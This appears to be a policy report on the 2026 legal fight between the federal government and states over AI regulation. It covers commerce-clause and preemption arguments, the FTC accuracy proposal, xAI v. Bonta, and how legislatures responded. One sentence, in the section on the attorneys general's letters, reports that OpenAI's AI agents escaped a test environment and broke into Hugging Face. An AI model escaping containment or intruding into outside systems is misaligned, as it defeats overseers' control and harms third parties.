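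Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts uphold a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike and affects other states only incidentally, unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state so that the boxes would advertise where the fruit came from. The Court ruled for the company, which already packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000.

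*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made the second and third arguments much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. The producers lost their challenge 5–4, even though almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states and farmers there would bear nearly all the cost.

All nine justices rejected the theory that a state law is invalid just because it has large practical effects in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the main opinion, said the beer case and others like it involved states trying to favour their own businesses or consumers. He left open a narrower objection to laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state.

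The justices split in a more complicated way over *Pike*. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges could not weigh a farmer's costs against voters' moral objection to cruelty. Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan kept the balancing test but found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The four dissenters would have let the case continue. Six justices therefore accepted the test, and five, including Barrett, thought the producers had alleged a substantial burden. *Pike* remains law, but a challenger now needs strong facts about harm to interstate trade itself.

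### California's SB 53 as a test case

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Covered companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

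A discrimination claim would probably fail at once. The duties are the same for a company from Texas as for one from California. Several of the largest developers are Californian, and xAI has its headquarters in Palo Alto. The revenue threshold favours small companies regardless of where they are based.

The department's best argument about SB 53's reach beyond California concerns models used only internally. SB 53 defines a developer by the computing power it uses, wherever it operates. Read literally, the law would require a Texas company that trains a large model in Tennessee and uses it only in its own Texas laboratory to tell California about the risks. California's pork rule, by contrast, applied only to meat sold in the state, so the department could argue that SB 53 fits the narrow objection that Gorsuch left open.

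California could answer that its courts presume state statutes apply only within the state unless the legislature clearly intended otherwise. The courts could therefore read the law to require some connection with California, such as customers or offices there. Even if a judge disagreed, the natural remedy would be to exempt the Texas laboratory and leave the law in force for everyone else. That would do little to help the largest developers, because they sell their products in California.

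The balancing test gives the department a broader argument. A company can hardly write a separate safety framework for each state, so the strictest state may set policy for the whole country. The department could cite *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), in which the Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on lorries. Arkansas required straight ones, so a lorry could not legally drive through both states without changing its mudguards.

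State rules on catastrophic risk do not yet clash like that. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, and a company that reports to both states within that time also meets California's deadline. The costs also look modest. If a company with $500 million in revenue spent a hypothetical $2 million a year complying with SB 53, that would be 0.4% of its revenue. The pork producers lost even though they alleged a 9.2% rise in the cost of raising each pig. Illinois's requirement of independent audits is a better target because it probably costs more than publishing a document, but higher costs alone would not be enough for a challenge to succeed.

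The department could also dispute the law's benefits. It might argue that an AI catastrophe would harm the whole country and that no one can show that a published framework makes one less likely. California would reply that it may protect its residents from dangers that also threaten other people. Judges are usually reluctant to reject a safety law because its benefits are hard to measure.

A commerce claim against SB 53 would probably fail unless the department had evidence that the laws disrupt the national market, for example that developers withhold models from some states because state rules conflict. Some justices the administration might otherwise count on are also skeptical of the doctrine behind such a claim. Thomas has long argued that it has no basis in the Constitution, and Gorsuch has expressed doubts.

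### What preemption requires

Preemption is a claim that federal law has displaced state law. Congress can say so explicitly in a statute, or a court can infer it from a conflict between the two laws or from the breadth of federal regulation.

| Kind | When it applies | Example | Position for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | A federal statute states that it displaces state law | The Airline Deregulation Act bars states from regulating air fares and routes | Congress has passed no general AI law with such a clause |
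| Conflict, by impossibility | Nobody can obey both laws | In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), federal rules stopped makers of generic drugs from changing their labels as state law required | The FTC suggests that some state laws may require deception |
| Conflict, by obstacle | The state law frustrates the purpose of the federal one | In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a claim that a car should have had an airbag undermined a federal rule that gave carmakers a choice | The FTC's theory could take this form |
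| Field | Federal law covers a subject so fully that it leaves states no room | In *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), a Michigan law intruded on federal regulation of natural gas companies | No federal scheme covers AI in this way |

Each kind of preemption depends on a federal statute or a regulation that Congress authorised, and the executive order is neither. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials.

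An agency has the same problem if it acts without authority from Congress. In 2017 the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and tried to stop states from adopting replacements. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that an agency without the power to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it. The Justice Department had already sued California over its net neutrality law, but it dropped the case in 2021 after a change of president. The law also survived a separate challenge by internet providers.

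That history suggests that the argument that a federal policy of light regulation can itself displace state AI laws is less likely to succeed. It could also affect the AI disclosure standard that Trump told the FCC to consider. Such a standard would preempt state laws only if the FCC could point to a statute that lets it regulate AI developers.

### "Existing Federal regulations"

Bondi's Department of Justice memorandum mentions only conflict with federal regulations. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* describes the ground more broadly, as conflict with federal "statutes or regulations". The difference matters little in practice, because a state law that conflicts with a statute would still count as "otherwise unlawful".

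Some federal rules already apply to AI in particular industries. The Food and Drug Administration approves certain medical devices that contain AI, and federal law bars states from adding different safety requirements for many of them. Federal vehicle standards can override state rules on the design of self-driving cars. The department could use such rules to challenge a state law on the same device or vehicle, but not a law on training data or catastrophic risk, which the rules do not cover.

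Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act comes closer to a general rule for online companies. It bars inconsistent state claims that would hold a website responsible for other people's content. But an AI company's own model generates its answers, so the section probably does not protect them. It also has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety plan.

### The FTC's proposal on "ideological" outputs

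The administration has mainly tried to find a conflict with existing law through a policy statement that Trump had ordered the FTC to issue by March 2026. The commissioners approved a draft 2–0 and released it on 1 July. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, with comments open until 31 July. No final version had been found by early December.

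The FTC relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choice. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI companies lead consumers to believe that their systems aim for the best and most accurate answer.
2. A company deceives consumers if it secretly designs a system to put another objective first.
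3. Wanting to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with section 5 and must yield.

The FTC's example of a violation was a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the company regards as "historical injustices" in the facts, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The commission did not treat a model's ordinary factual mistakes as deceptive in themselves. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

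In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado as its example of a state that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs. Colorado had replaced its AI Act by then. The commission acknowledged this in a footnote but wrote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter, the commission's reason is that developers could still be liable when customers use their products to discriminate. That liability comes from Colorado's existing discrimination laws, so the objection now has much less to do with AI.

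### Whether Colorado forces anyone to deceive

The earlier mortgage example shows why the conflict is hard to find. If a developer drops a factor that does not predict default, its model treats group B better and loses no accuracy, so the developer has nothing to hide. Correcting a model can even make it more accurate. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with colleagues from 19 other states and the District of Columbia, pointed to a genetic tool that worked less well for non-white patients because of its training data.

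If the developer fears liability for unequal results and drops a factor that does predict default, the model becomes slightly less accurate. The developer can satisfy both the FTC and Colorado by telling lenders about the change. The replacement law does not forbid that disclosure, and it requires developers to describe their systems' limits to deployers. Because the FTC itself proposes disclosure as a way to avoid liability, its proposal undermines any claim that a company cannot obey both laws.

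The obstacle argument for preemption is better. A court can set aside a state law that frustrates a federal purpose even if it is possible to comply with both state and federal law, although PPC Land describes conflict preemption as requiring impossibility. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might say laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers towards changes that are difficult to disclose fully. This argument does not require showing that the state makes anyone lie.

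The argument that section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act preempts state AI laws would require a court to infer a great deal from a general ban on deception. The International Center for Law & Economics told the commission that it knew of no state AI law that makes compliance with section 5 impossible. It thought the argument that state laws obstruct federal objectives was even weaker. The center's criticism carries weight because it prefers a uniform national policy to a patchwork of state rules. It noted that federal and state consumer protection laws have long operated side by side, and that *Schneidewind*, the commission's main precedent, was about natural gas.

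ICLE also doubted that companies had promised consumers as much accuracy as the FTC supposes. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and xAI warns users in Grok's terms not to treat its outputs as truth. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", but a court might regard that as mere sales talk. These warnings do not fully answer the FTC, however, because a user who expects honest mistakes may still not expect a company to sacrifice accuracy on purpose.

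Even a final statement would not bind a court. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) points out that policy statements lack the force of law and that judges now interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The Justice Department could cite the statement as the commission's considered view, and a judge could give it whatever weight its reasoning deserved.

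A formal regulation would be stronger, but in 1990 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC rule against state laws that restricted how optometrists could do business. The court found that Congress had not clearly given the commission power over states acting as sovereigns. A rule aimed at AI companies might avoid that defect, but the commission would still have to complete a long procedure and show that state laws conflicted with the rule.

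### Bills in Congress

Congress could remove most of these difficulties by passing an express preemption clause. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from two House members. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Unlike the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025, it would replace the state duties with some federal ones.

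If Congress enacted that language, SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for preemption because it regulates the companies that build the most powerful models. California's training-data law might be another. Colorado and Minnesota could argue that their laws don't target model development, since Colorado's replacement law mostly concerns how businesses use AI in decisions about people and Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools concerns what a product does. The bill would therefore help the department against laws it had not challenged in 2026, such as SB 53, but might not help it against the laws it did challenge that year.

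No preemption bill had become law by early December 2026. The administration also has a practical reason to want one, because each lawsuit can overturn only one state's law.

### Why companies argue free speech

The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, so AI companies are the natural parties to invoke it. They mainly claim that a state is controlling the speech in their models' output or forcing the companies themselves to speak by making them publish information. xAI made both claims in Colorado. These claims can be powerful because a state usually has to meet a demanding test to justify controlling the content of speech.

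Courts have not settled whether a model's output is the company's speech. ICLE compares chatbots with search engines, whose results some federal judges have treated as protected editorial choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in expression when they select and arrange posts. But Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice if it hands the decision to an AI system. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

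That question doesn't arise with disclosure laws, because they require the company itself to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can generally require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts scrutinize demands for opinions much more closely. In 2024, for example, Elon Musk's social media company X won an appeal against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation.

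Under this distinction, a law requiring a company to disclose where its training data came from is easier to defend than one requiring it to judge its own product. SB 53 is more vulnerable to challenge on this ground than California's training-data law, because the catastrophic-risk frameworks it requires contain predictions and judgments. California can reply that companies write their own frameworks and need not adopt the state's opinion on any disputed question.

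The speech argument also creates a problem for the administration, because if a model's answers are protected speech, the FTC has little basis for policing them for ideology. Public Knowledge and its fellow commenters compared the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. The commission would answer that it is policing false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer works for a specific false claim about a product but is weaker when the alleged deception is the model's political slant.

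The commission recognised the connection in a footnote that ICLE quotes. It wrote that a law restricting truthful speech because someone else might use that speech to discriminate would fail under the First Amendment, but treated this as a separate issue. A company could cite that footnote against Colorado's law and then use the same principle against the FTC.

### Whether the United States can assert companies' rights

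The federal government's own speech rights are not at stake when a state regulates xAI, so to sue over the First Amendment it would have to assert the rights of private companies. Congress has passed no general statute that lets it do so, and the law that let the department join the Colorado case does not cover speech claims. The First Amendment binds states only through the Fourteenth, so the 1980 appeals court ruling that limits federal suits over the Fourteenth Amendment is an obstacle here too.

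The department tried to overcome this difficulty in 2021, under President Joe Biden, when it sued Texas over a ban on most abortions. It argued that the United States could sue to protect its citizens' constitutional rights even without a statute authorizing the suit. A federal judge in Austin agreed and blocked the ban, but an appeals court suspended the order two days later. The Supreme Court took up the case and then dismissed it without deciding whether the government could sue. The Trump administration could revive the theory for AI companies, although many conservatives opposed the Texas case.

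The government can raise commerce and preemption claims in its own name more easily than free speech claims. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court let the United States seek an order against a railway strike that obstructed interstate commerce, and in 2012 the department won much of a preemption suit against Arizona's immigration law. This may be one reason Bondi's memorandum lists those grounds and does not mention free speech. The department can still support a company's speech claim by filing a brief, which does not require a right to sue.

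### *xAI v. Bonta*

The most advanced speech case on a state AI law is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company made claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. It argued that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague.

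Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). Some accounts say 5 March, but MLex had reported the ruling by the evening of the 4th. Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about how companies develop AI (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

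The judge denied the preliminary injunction without ruling the law constitutional, a point that Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* made to clients. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, but that was not enough for an injunction. xAI might do better later with evidence about its own datasets and the harm a summary would cause.

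The company first appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In May it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). On 22 July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. A separate brief filed that day, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argued that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. No ruling on the appeal had been found by early December.

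No filing by the United States had appeared either. Under the appeals courts' rules, a supporting brief is normally due seven days after the brief of the side it supports, so the department's ordinary deadline to back xAI passed in May, weeks after it had joined the company's case in Colorado. The Ninth Circuit could still invite the government's views or accept a late brief.

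## How other states responded

A weak legal case can still serve the administration if the threat of it stops states from passing laws. Several states outside Colorado dropped, narrowed or delayed AI bills in 2026 under federal pressure. Legislators who explained why mostly cited the risk of losing broadband money, not the risk of being sued. Illinois, New York and Connecticut went ahead despite the pressure.

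### Deterrence and defiance

Deterrence here means that legislators dropped, narrowed or delayed a bill and someone involved gave the federal threat as a reason. Defiance means that, after Trump signed the executive order on 11 December 2025, a state passed the kind of law the order criticises. Both are hard to measure. There is no record of bills that legislators decided not to file, and a legislator who never liked a bill can blame the White House for its failure. A new child-safety law is poor evidence of defiance because the White House had said it would not target such laws.

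Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told Levy that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. This suggests the order did not stop legislators from proposing bills, but it shows little about what happened to those bills afterwards. In Louisiana, sponsors filed theirs in February and, according to one of them, heard objections only later.

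### The threat to broadband money

The best-documented retreats happened in Virginia, Louisiana and Missouri, where legislators feared losing "non-deployment" money, the part of each state's federal broadband grant left after it pays for internet connections. Missouri stood to lose about $900 million, because federal officials had approved a plan to spend $814 million of its $1.7 billion grant on connections, according to Route Fifty's *Missouri AI regulations stall as lawmakers fear loss of rural broadband funds* (2026).

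The Missouri bill would make a person or organisation, not the software, liable for harm an AI system causes. During the debate a Republican senator, Jamie Burger, read Trump's entire order aloud and asked the sponsor, fellow Republican Joe Nicola, to comment. Nicola replied that "an executive order is not law", but later acknowledged that the money was the main reason for the opposition. The Senate eventually passed the bill by 20 votes to 10, My Leader Paper reported, so the threat delayed it there but did not stop it. It is unclear whether the bill became law.

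Louisiana's legislators had proposed nearly 20 AI bills. By the end of March, six legislators had shelved seven bills, according to Route Fifty's *Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats* (2026). Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two and said that "rural Louisiana needs that broadband money". He and others said that Governor Jeff Landry's office had asked them to withdraw their bills. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped a bill on insurers' use of AI after learning that it put the same broadband money at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

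In Virginia, Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, required any AI bill to protect the grant, avoid conflict with the state's data-protection law, and have its cost covered by the budget. His committee postponed bills on companion chatbots and on health insurers' use of AI, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). Hayes also turned his own bill, which would have certified trustworthy AI providers, into a study. He told a reporter that $1.48 billion was at stake, according to WHRO (2026), but that is Virginia's whole grant. He gave his committee a figure of just over $800 million, which is closer to the amount at risk under the order.

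Some of Hayes's colleagues doubted that the danger was real. Senator Saddam Salim, who sponsored the insurance bill, called the order a "smoke screen" for excessive caution. He didn't think his bill would have cost Virginia the money and said the state could have sued if it had. Other legislators had their own objections to regulation. Burger doubted that a Missouri law could control a technology that crosses state lines, and one of his Republican colleagues disliked regulation in general. The broadband money may have given them another reason to oppose a bill they already distrusted.

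The threat also stopped bills that the administration had little reason to oppose. One of the postponed Virginia bills was about minors' use of chatbots, and one of the shelved Louisiana bills would have limited how chatbots interact with children. Legislators had no official definition of an "onerous" law, so a cautious committee could treat almost any AI bill as a risk. In February the chief of staff of the agency that runs the broadband fund said the agency was still trying to narrow the definition.

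California, a Democratic state, had already dropped a bill on a different issue because of the same fund. In June 2025, Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew her bill to require internet providers to offer $15 plans. She said new federal rules for the fund put $1.86 billion at risk.

### Calls and a memo from the White House

White House officials also lobbied states directly. Utah's HB 286, by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans. Its computing threshold and deadline for incident reports matched those in California's SB 53. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo from the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs dated 12 February, called it "an unfixable bill". The memo contained no legal argument and did not mention lawsuits or money.

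The House majority leader then set the bill aside, and it never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, which is probably a mistake. The White House memo may not have been the only cause, because the bill had already been stuck in the House since the beginning of February, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). But House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns, and the bill's Senate sponsor said the White House had raised national security concerns, which he did not explain.

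Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, objected to the interference and said that states should regulate AI. The bill did not hurt Fiefia politically. He beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5% in a Republican primary in June, although a single local primary shows little about what voters think of AI regulation.

In Tennessee, the White House got a bill narrowed instead of stopped. Senator Ken Yager, also a Republican, told a committee on 7 April that he had amended his bill "at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The amendment removed the rules for large AI models but kept those for chatbots. A similar Nebraska bill was also narrowed to cover only chatbots after White House officials spoke to legislators. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the White House had also called Missouri's Nicola to discuss softening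 his bill.

Florida is a less clear case. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted limits on AI and the state Senate approved them, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to support them. The administration had contacted Perez about the bill, according to News From The States. But WUSF (2026) quoted Perez in March as saying that the House agreed with the White House that AI policy belonged at the national level, and he still held that view in late April. He may therefore have opposed the bill even without federal pressure.

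| State | What happened | Broadband money | White House contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Committee postponed several bills | A main reason given | None reported |
| Louisiana | Six legislators shelved seven bills | A main reason given | Calls with the Senate president |
| Missouri | Senate delayed a bill, then passed it | A main reason given | Call with the sponsor |
| Utah | House set aside a bill on large developers | Not a reported reason | One-sentence memo |
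| Tennessee | Sponsor narrowed his bill to chatbots | Not a reported reason | Call with the sponsor |
| Nebraska | Legislators narrowed a bill to chatbots | Not a reported reason | Talks with legislators |
| Florida | House did not pass the Senate's bill | Not a reported reason | Contact with the House speaker |

### Why lawsuits frightened legislators less

No legislator in these seven states is on record as backing down for fear of a Justice Department lawsuit. Virginia Delegate Michelle Maldonado came closest when she blamed the order's "chilling effect" for the failure of her chatbot bill and said the administration had gone after states. But she did not specify lawsuits, and her committee chair talked about money.

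The difference makes sense, because a state whose AI law is struck down loses its legal costs but otherwise ends up where it would have been if its legislators had given up. Losing $900 million for rural internet would also hurt people who may not care about AI regulation, and the federal government can impose that penalty without winning in court.

The two threats partly overlap, since a task force lawsuit could also put a state's other federal grants at risk. But the retreats in Virginia, Utah, Louisiana and Tennessee all came before 24 April, when the department first filed in court against a state AI law. Legislators in those states were reacting to the order and to the people who called them.

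### The states that went ahead

The Colorado intervention did not deter Illinois, whose legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously in May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. When Levy asked the sponsor, Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, about Trump's threat, she answered, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The law goes further than the catastrophic-risk laws of California and New York by making developers hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies.

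The legal risk to Illinois may have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the state's bill (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). Companies that publicly endorse a law are unlikely to bring the kind of lawsuit the Justice Department has so far relied on, although xAI or another developer still could.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump issued his order. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. There is no sign that federal pressure has made New York less willing to enforce it.

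James Maroney, the Democratic state senator who leads Connecticut's work on AI, responded to a draft of Trump's order with "We won't back down", according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Opposes Trump's Draft Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). After Trump signed the order, Maroney told Pluribus News that it "doesn't change my plans". Governor Ned Lamont signed the resulting law on 2 June. It combines AI rules with social media protections for young people and worker training, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). Lamont said the state could "no longer wait for Washington". By July, Maroney and two other leading senators wanted Connecticut to pass a law in 2027 like Illinois's.

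Connecticut's law is partly about children, so it tests the administration's tolerance less than Illinois's does. Trump did not cause every compromise in 2026. Levy noted that legislators had already moved away from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers responsible for bias, after governors vetoed or resisted them. A narrower bill in 2026 may reflect that experience more than fear of the task force.

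All fifty states share in the broadband fund, so the money alone cannot explain why only some retreated. Most of the documented retreats happened in Republican-led legislatures, where the White House could also appeal to party loyalty. Virginia is the main exception, since Hayes is a Democrat. Even in Republican states, many legislators resented the pressure. On 3 March more than 50 Republicans from 22 states asked Trump to ease it, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed out that his order had made an exception for child safety.

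In June, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed a proposal in Congress to freeze some state AI laws for three years. They warned that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court" against the states, and they saw a new federal statute as the more serious legal danger.

### Letters from the attorneys general

State attorneys general would have to defend these laws in court, and many opposed federal preemption before the task force existed. On 25 November 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General sent Congress a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. They listed state laws against sexual deepfakes, deception of voters, rent-setting by algorithm and AI-generated spam calls. They argued that a broad federal ban on such laws would keep states from responding quickly to new dangers.

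The signatories included the attorneys general of Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana, where legislators later backed down. This suggests that the retreats did not come from a general belief in those states that only Washington should regulate AI. But the letter was about a proposed act of Congress. Trump had not yet signed his executive order, and the signatories did not promise to resist one.

By September 2026, the attorneys general were asking for much more. After OpenAI admitted that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, 26 of them called on Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately. They wanted federal safety testing, a public investigation of incidents and international cooperation to manage the pace of AI development, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect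 Americans* (2026). They also insisted that Congress leave state laws in place and let state officials enforce the new federal rules.

Most of the Republicans who had signed the first letter did not sign the second. Of the 24 states represented on the second letter, only Oklahoma appears to have had a Republican attorney general. The others had not necessarily given in to Trump, since the second letter asked for far more regulation than the first, and a conservative could reasonably support state authority without wanting Congress to slow AI down. Colorado's Philip Weiser did not sign the first letter but signed the second, by which time the Justice Department was his opponent in court.

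### Suing AI companies under older laws

Republican attorneys general were more willing to take AI companies to court. On 14 October, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, and seven of their attorneys general were Republicans, Zweifel-Keegan reported. The states were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and exposing minors to harm. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

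These cases rest largely on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Arkansas added claims including negligence and violations of its online privacy law for minors, and Montana used its data privacy law. In mid-November California also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without proper safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

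The task force would find such suits hard to attack because they rest on general consumer laws, not AI laws. Yet the eight states want court orders that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI until it adopts certain safeguards, which would burden the company far more than a duty to publish a safety plan. Nebraska's legislators narrowed their AI bill after hearing from the White House in the spring, but the state's attorney general still sued in the autumn.

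The Justice Department could still file a brief supporting OpenAI, but there is no record of it doing so. Federal officials were also investigating. On the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safeguards.

### No state lawsuit over the order

No state is known to have sued over Executive Order 14365 or the task force. In January, Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* (2026) still discussed such a suit as a possibility. The Connecticut business group CBIA wrote in *White House Moves to Preempt State AI Laws* that it expected attorneys general to challenge any cut in funding. But in June, Levy found no sign that the White House had withheld money from any state over its AI laws, and the Commerce Department is not known to have published the list that would trigger the broadband penalty.

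A state that sued before then would struggle to show that the order had harmed it. A state loses nothing merely because the task force exists, and it can raise all its defences if the department challenges one of its laws. The broadband threat could therefore influence legislators for most of a year before a judge could easily review it.

No other state is known to have filed a brief defending a state AI law, though states do file such briefs in related disputes. In May, 18 attorneys general supported Colorado's law on social media warning labels, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). Other states had little chance to file a brief in the Colorado AI case, because the parties agreed to pause it within three weeks. They had a better opportunity in the appeal over California's training-data law, and a brief filed there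 could have gone unnoticed.

### The administration's account

The White House does not deny contacting state legislators, but it describes the contacts differently. A person familiar with the talks in Tennessee and Nebraska told Axios that they were part of wider conversations about the president's priorities. By this account, the talks were ordinary politics, in which state officials listened to a president most of them support and changed their minds. That is plausible for Perez in Florida but less convincing for Cox in Louisiana, who said he liked the bill he was giving up.

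The administration also regards the new state laws as a reason for Congress to act. In its March legislative recommendations, it argued that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. By that reasoning, each new state requirement, such as Illinois's on audits, strengthens the case for a single national law. Fiefia and Vermont's Monique Priestley, a Democrat, lead a group of state legislators who are trying instead to reduce the conflicts by coordinating their AI policies.

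Congress may settle the argument through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. According to Broadband Breakfast, one section would bar states from requiring developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents, but would leave in place state rules that protect minors. Those requirements are the core of the Illinois law. But according to a summary that Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published on 19 November, the bill would let states keep laws that protect the public more strongly. The sponsors may therefore not have decided how much state law the bill would displace.
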